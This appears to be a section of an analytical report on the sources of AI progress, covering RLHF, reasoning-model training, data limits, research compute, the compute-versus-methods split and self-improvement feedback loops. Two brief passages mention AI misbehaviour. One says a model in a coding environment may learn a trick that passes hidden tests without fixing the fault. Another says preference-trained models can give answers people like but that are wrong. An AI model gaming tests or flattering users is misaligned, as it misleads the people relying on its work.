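A model trained only to predict text isn't necessarily helpful. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI dealt with this by training GPT-3 further on people's judgements, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

*InstructionCP* (2024) lists the components of the method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from answers that people have written to sample requests. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. If it gives answers A and B the scores *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

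σ(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ),

the same S-shaped function that Epoch uses for its index. A lead of two points means a predicted preference of 88 per cent. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, which can judge far more answers than people could read. Later variants of the method do without a separate reward model, and one needs only a label of good or bad for each answer.

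*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) provides some of the best evidence for this view. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt.

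That fall suggests that GPT-3 already had some of the ability and that preference training brought it out. The small model still lacked the knowledge of a model over 100 times its size, and would presumably have done worse on a hard factual test. Preference training made models more useful for a given amount of pre-training, which matters to customers and to revenue, but it explains less of the rise in scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks.

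### Problems with checkable answers

Human judgement is slow to collect, and a model trained on it can learn to give answers that people like but that are wrong. For some problems, a computer can check the answer instead, by comparing it with the known one or, if the answer is a program, by running tests on it. Reinforcement learning on such problems produced the reasoning models.

OpenAI announced the first of them, o1, in September 2024 and published little about its training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own method in detail when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. It started from a base model that had learned to predict text and had the model write a group of solutions to each problem. A simple program gave a reward for a correct final answer and another for setting out the work in the required format. It did not mark the reasoning itself. The algorithm then compared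 each solution with the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*,

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for solution *i*. It made solutions with a positive *A* more likely in future and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn nothing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A rare success therefore has a strong effect on the model.

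DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers. During training, the share of problems it solved in one attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its solutions also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, though DeepSeek had given it no worked solutions to copy. On the same exam, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did not have this training, solved 12 per cent of the problems, and its o1 model solved 74 per cent.

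These gains are very large, but the exam has only 30 problems a year, and neither comparison holds computation per answer constant. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the extra compute in longer answers, which the new training taught the models to use.

The method also depends on the base model. If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model must succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can make it succeed often, and large-scale pre-training is the usual way to reach that point. For example, when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, it scored 47 per cent on the exam, compared with 72.6 per cent when the same model was trained on solutions written by R1. Interconnects likewise judged in 2025 that this kind of training mainly helped models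 in fields already covered in pre-training, and that learning entirely new kinds of problem remained an open research area.

The timing of the 2024 break fits this view well. The best score on the Epoch index rose 15 points between April and December of that year, and nearly 13 of those points came after June, with o1. The break in METR's data came in October, the month after OpenAI announced o1. The gains were also clearest in mathematics and programming, as one would expect if training on checkable answers caused them.

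A single discovery explains a one-time jump more easily than two years of faster growth. The faster pace on Epoch AI's index has continued since then, and adopting a technique once can't keep raising scores by itself. Developers had to give it more compute, harder problems and better base models. Models without reasoning also improved faster, which suggests that pre-training or data got better over the same months. Most likely, reinforcement learning on checkable problems started the acceleration and gave other inputs a productive new use, and those inputs then sustained the faster pace.

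### How much human text is left

Training sets for language models have grown about 2.5-fold a year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates the growth at 2.4-fold, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9 to 3.0.

Most of this growth follows from the growth in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, combined with *C* ≈ 6*ND*, gives the best amount of data for a given training run:

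*D* = √(20*C*/6).

Data should therefore grow with the square root of compute. When compute grows fivefold a year, text should grow 2.2 times, which is nearly all of the observed growth. Developers collected more text largely because they had the chips to use it, so the quantity of text is weak evidence that data was an independent cause. The case for data has to rest on its quality and kind.

The supply of text is also finite. Villalobos and colleagues estimated it from the size of Google's index and from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. They converted images and video into equivalent amounts of text.

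| Source | Trillion tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | not estimated |
| Video | 1,350 | not estimated |

Much of the indexed web is too low in quality to train on. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that, after removing duplicates, developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of it without much loss of performance. But a model can learn from the same text several times, with diminishing returns, and they estimated that repetition increases the effective supply at most fivefold. If a quarter of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and repetition triples the effective supply, the total is about 380 trillion. Their central estimate is about 400 trillion, enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

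If 2024 trends continued, they expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Training models on five times as many tokens per parameter, which makes them smaller and cheaper to run, would exhaust it a year earlier. Grok 4's training run, the largest with a published estimate, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that had gone to pre-training, it would have called for about 41 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the stock. Text from private messages and closed platforms could delay the limit by about a year and a half, but several companies control it, and using it would seriously violate people's privacy.

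Filtering has helped developers get more from the text they have. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues describe, carefully filtered web pages made a better training set than hand-picked collections. In another, keeping only a tenth of the raw data gave the best results. The researchers nevertheless expect only modest further gains from data selection. In one comparison, it helped about as much as 20 per cent more data.

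### Data that people and models make

Paying people to write ordinary text would not enlarge the supply much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Data are worth buying when they are scarce and aimed at a particular skill, as with an expert's solution to a difficult problem or a lawyer's corrections to a draft.

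According to Interconnects, laboratories commonly pay thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that look almost identical to the problems in popular benchmarks. This practice helps explain how scores on a new test can rise from near zero to near full marks within 18 months. It is evidence that data drive measured progress, but also a reason to doubt how far that progress extends beyond the tests. Nobody outside the companies can say how much these purchases contribute to the gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data.

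Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to check solutions, not finished text. For long tasks, developers build practice environments. One for software work might contain a program with a known fault, tools for editing and running it, and hidden tests that determine the reward. A model can attempt the same task thousands of times, so one environment yields far more training material than one written solution. Someone still has to design the task and make sure the tests reward a proper repair, since the model will learn whatever raises its reward, including a trick that passes the tests without fixing the fault.

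Models can also write training data for later models, and they can produce enough of it. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Whether such text helps depends mostly on whether there is a reliable way to separate good output from bad.

A model that solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of five will, if given 16 attempts, get at least one right about 97 per cent of the time. If a computer can identify the correct solutions and discard the others, the next model learns from material much better than its predecessor's average work. Villalobos and colleagues point to successes of this kind in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned from computer-generated geometry problems and proofs. Even in these fields the check is imperfect, because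 a correct final answer may rest on faulty reasoning.

Training on unchecked model output can make a model worse. If an expression occurs once in 10,000 sentences, a sample of 10,000 generated sentences will miss it 37 per cent of the time, and a new model trained only on that sample cannot learn it. Over several generations of models, rare words, facts and styles disappear, and the output becomes more uniform and less realistic. Adding human text to the training data reduces this loss. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) raises the same concern about linguistic diversity and notes that nobody can reliably verify the quality of generated text on open-ended subjects.

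Researchers find some useful data by luck. Interconnects describes a case from Tülu 3, an openly documented training project. A small set of generated examples, made to teach a model to follow instructions, unexpectedly improved its mathematics and reasoning too. If such effects are common, progress depends on people who examine data closely and try many mixtures.

### Researchers and their experiments

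The number of people doing this work has grown quickly. The Information reported that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a forum post that compares several sources, gives annual growth of 2-fold for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for Google DeepMind. Its alternative figures, based on Epoch's counts, are 1.7-fold for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic.

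All these figures are rough measures of research effort. Epoch AI's *AI Companies* counts full-time staff, so it includes people in sales and support and leaves out part-time contractors who write training data. A company that hired mainly salespeople would appear to have expanded its research. A newcomer also counts the same as an inventor of the transformer.

These researchers use most of the compute that companies set aside for developing models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI's 2024 figures with those of two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

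| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various sizes, data generation, basic research and models the companies never released. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

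Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on documents the company had shown investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter, and had to guess over how many years OpenAI spread part of the cost. The cost of training GPT-4.5 is also very uncertain. Multiplying the low ends of Epoch's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price gives $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion, though even that is only about a quarter of the $5 billion. The shares also measure spending rather than computing operations. Experiments usually leave chips idle for longer than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending.

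Companies spend so much on experiments because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and theory rarely predicts which ideas will fail. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size, for example, was mistaken partly because it relied on models that were too small. Companies at the frontier have many plausible directions to test. Those behind them should need fewer experiments because they can learn from publications, rumours or the leaders' own models. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share does not fit, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

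The spending on experiments supports the view that discovering methods is the larger part of the work, but it also makes those discoveries dependent on chips. How dependent they are is determined by how far researchers can replace experiments with careful thought. If they can do so easily, a company with twice the staff and the same chips should discover noticeably more, whereas if each idea needs a large test, the extra staff will have to wait for chips to become available.

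Economists have tried to measure this from how companies responded to changes in the relative price of staff and chips, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the findings were inconclusive. Past growth doesn't help much either, because staff and compute rose together, with staff growing two- to threefold a year and the total supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

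## How the gains divide between compute and methods

Research discoveries depend on both staff and chips, so their contributions are hard to separate. Dividing the gains in a finished model looks easier. A new model outperforms an old one partly because it was trained with more compute and partly because its methods use that compute better. Proponents of the compute view and the methods view disagree about how much each contributes.

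### Dividing a product

Suppose training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute, their product, then grows fifteenfold. Because the two factors multiply, neither has a share of the fifteen in the ordinary sense, but their logarithms add up, and researchers usually divide those:

compute's share = ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.61 / 2.71 ≈ 59 per cent.

Methods get the other 41 per cent. Epoch AI's interval for the growth of compute, fourfold to sixfold, would move compute's share only between 56 and 62 per cent. The growth of efficiency is much less certain and makes more difference:

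| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Compute's share | Methods' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 80% | 20% |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% | 41% |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 47% | 53% |

Methods would have to improve fivefold a year to match compute.

### An estimate from 231 models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, worked from published results. They collected more than 400 language models that researchers had tested on three standard bodies of text, and found the size, training data and date they needed for 231 of them. They then took the Chinchilla formula for a model's loss and let newer methods stand in for greater scale. In their version, a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, published in year *Y*, performs as if it had

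*N* × e^(*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) parameters and *D* × e^(*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) tokens,

where *Y*₀ is a reference year. The fitted values of *a* and *b* give the yearly rates at which better methods stretch each parameter and each token. Since training compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, efficiency as a whole grows at the rate *a* + *b*.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year. The 95 per cent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, which covers most of the range in the table above. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a similar median with an even wider interval. Methods seemed to improve markedly faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but splitting the data at other years showed little difference, and Ho and colleagues did not consider this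 strong evidence of a speed-up.

The estimated rate, if it held from 2014 to 2023, implies that better methods improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a rise in effective compute of about 22 billion-fold, and growth in training compute accounts for 58 per cent of that rise on a logarithmic scale.

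Compute's share of the gains is larger in a second calculation, which divides the fall in error rather than the growth in effective compute. Users care about the fall in error, and it need not divide in the same way. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a technique from game theory. They added the contributors (a larger model, more data, and better use of each) to an old model in every possible order and averaged how much each one lowered the predicted error. Larger models and more data account for 81 per cent of the improvement between a recurrent network of 2012 and GPT-3, and 93 per cent between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. Across all the comparisons, compute's share ranged from 60 to 95 per cent.

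The 22,000-fold saving comes from compounding a yearly rate over many years, and no pair of models in the data shows a saving of even 10,000 times. Newer models also tended to have both newer methods and more compute, so the effects of the two are hard to separate statistically. The estimate counts cleaner training data as an improvement in method and leaves out everything after pre-training. It also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models.

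### Retraining the old designs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that last assumption by training their own models. They began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, a procedure called ablation. For each replacement, they measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

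The compute savings were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer's calculation instead of after it. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave a 1.67-fold saving, a newer way of recording the order of tokens gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5 per cent difference.

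These savings multiply to 21.7-fold, including the switch from a recurrent network to a transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer with the recurrent network directly, the saving was only 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than in the original Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Testing one part at a time therefore overstates what each contributed.

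They then included rough figures from other research: twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, threefold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total was still only about 76-fold, or 1/290 of 22,000.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and recurrent networks of the common LSTM type with 1.6 to 20.5 million. Above a floor of 1.9, the loss *L* fell with training compute *C* as follows:

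- transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)
- recurrent network: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the recurrent network's, so its advantage grows with scale. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, a recurrent network needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. On the fitted curves, the recurrent network needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the compute budgets of 2017, it would have needed about 77 times as much.

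Other improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale that Gundlach and colleagues tried. Putting four older components back into the transformer at once hardly changed the slope of its curve, and changing the optimiser hardly changed it either.

The Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and data also pays off more in larger runs, because the older advice from Kaplan and colleagues goes further wrong as compute grows. Extrapolated to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, the gains are:

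| Source of the gain | Saving in compute | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The transformer and the rebalancing together make up 88 per cent. Spread over 2012–2023, the total is about 2.1-fold a year.

This leaves a 6.5-fold gap between the reconstruction and the 22,000-fold statistical estimate. Better data, many small innovations or an error in the extrapolation could explain it. The statistical estimate could also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill, who argued in a 2025 note that it may be inflated about tenfold because better methods and larger budgets tend to arrive together. If so, the estimate should be nearer 2,200-fold, somewhat below the reconstruction.

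### How far the extrapolation holds

All the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. By the rule *C* ≈ 6*ND*, the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and the 2023 budget is some 65,000 times that. When the curves are extrapolated that far, a small error in their slopes produces a very large error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the difference between the slopes by 25 per cent, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Making the same change in a different way gave totals from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but it also altered the predicted losses at scales where they had measurements.

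The comparison with recurrent networks may be unfair in either direction. Researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers and have hardly studied large LSTMs, so careful tuning could narrow the gap. But the training passages were only 128 tokens long, and longer texts should widen the gap because recurrent networks tend to lose early information.

The estimated 3.7-fold saving from rebalancing was calculated rather than found by experiment, and the calculation used the Chinchilla formula's original coefficients, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The corrected coefficients give a saving of about 2.4-fold. Using them would increase the transformer's share of the gain but leave the total unchanged, because Gundlach and colleagues obtained that share by taking the rebalancing out of a larger measured gain.

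The experiments give good evidence that a few large changes mattered much more than many small ones, and that the transformer's advantage grew over the range tested. They give only weak evidence for any particular estimate of the total gain. They did not test different datasets or any methods introduced after 2023, so they cannot explain the faster progress since 2024.

### When a method needs scale to pay off

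The division at the start of this section assumes that capability depends on efficiency multiplied by compute. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the results on scale rule this out, and they offer an extreme alternative. Let *A* be the quality of the methods and *T* the training compute, and let capability be

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Better methods now help only a developer with enough compute to use them.

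Suppose *A* and *T* both rise from 10 to 100, so capability rises from 100 to 10,000. If compute rises first, capability goes to 1,000, and better methods then bring another tenfold gain, so each gets half the credit. If methods improve first, capability stays at 100, and compute then brings the whole hundredfold gain. The start and end are the same in both cases, but compute's share is 50 per cent in one and 100 per cent in the other. Averaging the two, as Shapley values do, gives compute 75 per cent, but that figure reflects a convention for sharing a joint gain, not a fact about what caused it.

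The measured rate of progress also depends on which old method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise unchanged. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute increases. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so by that comparison efficiency does not grow. Part of the apparent steady improvement in methods may therefore be one old discovery becoming more valuable as compute budgets rise.

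Most of the transformer's advantage would have gone unused if compute budgets had stayed small, which strengthens the case for compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods might have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, compared with 32-fold for hardware under Moore's law. But the same curves imply that a developer who had bought all the later chips and kept the recurrent network would have fallen hundreds of times behind. Most of the gain came from combining more compute with better methods, and any percentage split of that part depends on an arbitrary rule.

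Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pattern may also have arisen because researchers expected compute budgets to keep growing and so looked for methods that suit large budgets. If compute had been scarce, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well in small models. If this explanation is right, the past record understates what methods could have achieved without more compute.

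### Estimates beyond pre-training

All the estimates so far concern how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues list two recent estimates that cover the whole training process, including reinforcement learning. One, from a 2025 paper by Whitfill and others, is 3.5-fold a year. The other, from a 2026 essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is tenfold a year. They also report a simple measure of progress on an old task: the compute needed to match GPT-2's pre-training loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The next table applies each rate to the same fivefold growth in compute.

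| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 95% |
| Pre-training, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | 68% |
| Pre-training to GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | 63% |
| Pre-training, statistical fit to 231 models | 2.7-fold | 62% |
| Whole training process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 56% |
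| Whole training process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 41% |

Scale accounts for much of the difference between the first two rows, which come from the same experiments. The gap between pre-training and the whole process probably comes from reasoning techniques, which reduce the pre-training compute needed roughly tenfold. Spread over two years, that reduction is about 3.2-fold a year. Multiplied by the 2.7-fold a year from pre-training, it gives about 8.5-fold a year, not far from the highest estimate in the table. However, a one-off reduction cannot sustain that rate, and Gundlach and colleagues note that reasoning models cost substantially more to run.

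Estimates also depend on which tasks are measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes efficiency gains on tasks that AI can already do from the ability to do new ones. It combines four estimates of the efficiency gains: 3.2-fold a year from the prices of open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, 2.7-fold from the fit to 231 models, 2.5-fold from image recognition, and 1.09-fold from the part of the gain that does not depend on scale. The weighted result is about 2.5-fold a year. Half the weight goes to the price figure, which rests on a small set of models over a short period and concerns the compute needed to run a model, not to train one.

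Before adjustment, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. These falls partly reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Distillation makes catching up much cheaper than developing an ability first, because someone else has already paid for the large model. Very high rates of this kind describe how quickly an existing ability becomes cheap, so they should not be used to divide progress at the frontier between compute and methods.

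For new abilities, Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth in METR's time horizon to methods, with a range of 31 to 71 per cent. This estimate uses the 2025 figure for whole-process efficiency and compute growth of 4.5-fold a year. Methods get a similar share, 52 per cent, in Epoch AI's December 2025 paper on combining benchmarks into one scale, which by Tadepalli's account attributes 0.30 units of yearly progress to software and 0.27 to compute.

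These results attribute about half of the gains to methods, slightly more than the pre-training estimates do. The two sets of estimates are not fully independent, though, because the time-horizon figure uses the same logarithmic rule to divide up effective compute. It also assumes that the horizon grows in step with effective compute, without observing which improvements lengthened it. If reinforcement learning lengthened the horizon in a way that the rule misses, the 46 per cent figure would be wrong even if its inputs were accurate.

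On present evidence, more compute probably explains over half of the improvement in pre-training since the early 2010s. For progress since 2024, the split between compute and methods could be nearly even or favour methods. Explanations for the acceleration differ most over this recent period, which also has the poorest data on compute.

### What would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to disclose how much compute they have used to train models since 2024 and how much they use in post-training. Without these numbers, researchers cannot tell whether a better model used better methods or just more compute. The group also asks for measurements of efficiency at several scales, which would show how much of the gain from better methods depends on using more compute.

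An experiment could directly test whether the gains from a new design depend on the amount of compute. A laboratory would train an old design and a new one on the same data, each with a small and a large compute budget. If the new design saved the same proportion of compute at both budgets, its contribution could be separated from that of compute. If it saved much more at the larger budget, the difference would indicate how much of the gain came from combining the new design with more compute. Repeating the comparison with old and new datasets would separate the effect of data from that of design, and repeating it with and without reinforcement learning would cover the change that came with reasoning models.

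A modest experiment would test the LSTM extrapolation. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM needs 29 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. To match one trained with a hundred times as much, it would need about 170 times the transformer's compute, or roughly 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is far less than the 3 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-3. If the LSTM caught up with much less compute than predicted, the 3,360-fold total would be too high, and so would the share of it that depends on scale.

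## The view that the inputs reinforce one another

Some researchers argue that no single input drove AI progress, because a gain in one helps pay for or produce the others. Better models bring in money for chips, attract users whose activity produces data, and help with the research behind the next model. These researchers are trying to explain why compute and methods both grew for so long, whereas any division of the gains between the two takes that growth as given.

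### Three loops

A more capable model does more work that customers will pay for, which raises its developer's revenue and attracts investors who expect more. The developer buys chips and uses them for a larger training run, which produces a more capable model. Some of the chips go to experiments or to running AI agents for the company's own researchers, which also improves methods. Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investment, not revenue, pays for most of what the laboratories spend. The loop can therefore continue for years while investors expect future returns, but it would weaken if they lost confidence.

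People give a more capable model more kinds of work, and their requests, corrections and finished documents can become training data for its successor. Developers also use revenue to buy data written by experts.

In the research loop, a model helps to find a better method, the method makes the next model more capable, and that model helps more. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent built on language models, took the first step when it found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite it as an early case. The reduction is small, but it frees chips for training a slightly better model, which may find further improvements.

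Such loops are common in technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes, for example, that faster chips run better chip-design software. The existence of a loop is therefore weak evidence of acceleration, which depends on how much further improvement each gain produces.

### Why ideas become harder to find

The usual starting point is a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the rate at which a technology improves is

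d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*),

where *A* is the level of the technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ* is at most one. When it is less than one, twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. The exponent *β* is above zero and represents the exhaustion of easy ideas.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *δL*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. If *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in the technology halves its growth rate unless the number of researchers doubles. If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate keeps falling.

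Computer chips are the standard example. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported from an earlier version of the work that the industry's research productivity was falling by about 6.8 per cent a year. Chip density kept doubling roughly every two years because companies kept hiring more researchers.

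Those same figures are less discouraging for a feedback loop than they first appear. Research effort had to grow by about 7 per cent a year to make chip density grow by about 41 per cent, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. Ideas became harder to find, but research still yielded a lot. Progress didn't run away, because denser chips couldn't do the research themselves and the extra effort had to come from people.

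AI may remove that limit. Suppose AI systems do all the research and *A* is their efficiency. The amount of research labour is then the available compute *K* multiplied by *A*. Putting *KA* in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δK*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*).

With compute fixed, growth speeds up if the exponent of *A* is greater than one, which requires *λ* to be greater than *β*. Economists call the ratio *λ*/*β* the return to research. A return of 1.2 means that each doubling of research effort eventually yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency, which is more than enough to double the effort again. If the return is 0.8, each doubling of effort yields too little efficiency to do so, and progress slows.

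### When a loop sustains itself

AI systems still do only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general model. They describe each arrow in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength. If a 1 per cent increase in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.3 per cent, the research loop has a strength of 0.6.

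Earlier discoveries also affect later ones directly, as in Jones's model, and this effect adds to that of the loop. If it is 0.3, the total is 0.9, and progress would slow if staff and chips stopped growing. If AI became more useful, so that the 0.3 per cent gain in discovery rose to 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would keep speeding up without more staff or chips. If the total were exactly one, growth would be exponential and steady.

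To make the condition measurable, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three terms. Progress accelerates on its own if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They take both to be threefold a year, so the return is 1. They measure capability on the Epoch index, where multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 (the number *e*) adds roughly 6.5 points. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

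The actual rise was probably smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, which gives

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59,

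or 0.56 without the rounding. By this estimate, the research loop is well short of sustaining an acceleration.

A loop with a strength below one still amplifies growth that comes from outside it. In the same equations, if research staff and experimental chips keep growing steadily, a loop with a constant strength of 0.59 eventually makes efficiency grow about 2.4 times as fast as it would with no loop, even with fixed training compute. A strengthening research loop could therefore speed up progress long before it could sustain itself. However, it explains the break of 2024 poorly, since the measurable help from AI came mostly later.

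### The guesses behind 0.59

None of the three terms is firmly known. The return to research depends on how fast efficiency grows, and published estimates of that rate differ greatly. The next table varies only the efficiency growth rate and keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year.

| Efficiency growth per year | Return to research | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.68 | 0.40 |
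| 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.23 |

The highest estimate would put the loop above the threshold. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold. Cunningham and colleagues can't calculate its growth without knowing how laboratories divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, which no laboratory publishes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If running these models has become a large expense, recent research effort has grown faster than the calculation assumes and the return is lower.

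The fourfold productivity gain is the weakest figure. It is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only the engineers' work, whereas research effort includes chips for experiments. If total effort only doubled, the 9 per cent would fall to 4.4 per cent and the loop to 0.28.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The total gain would still be fourfold, but productivity would have grown by about 19 per cent a point over the last four, above the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be increasing, so 0.59 may be out of date even if it was right on average.

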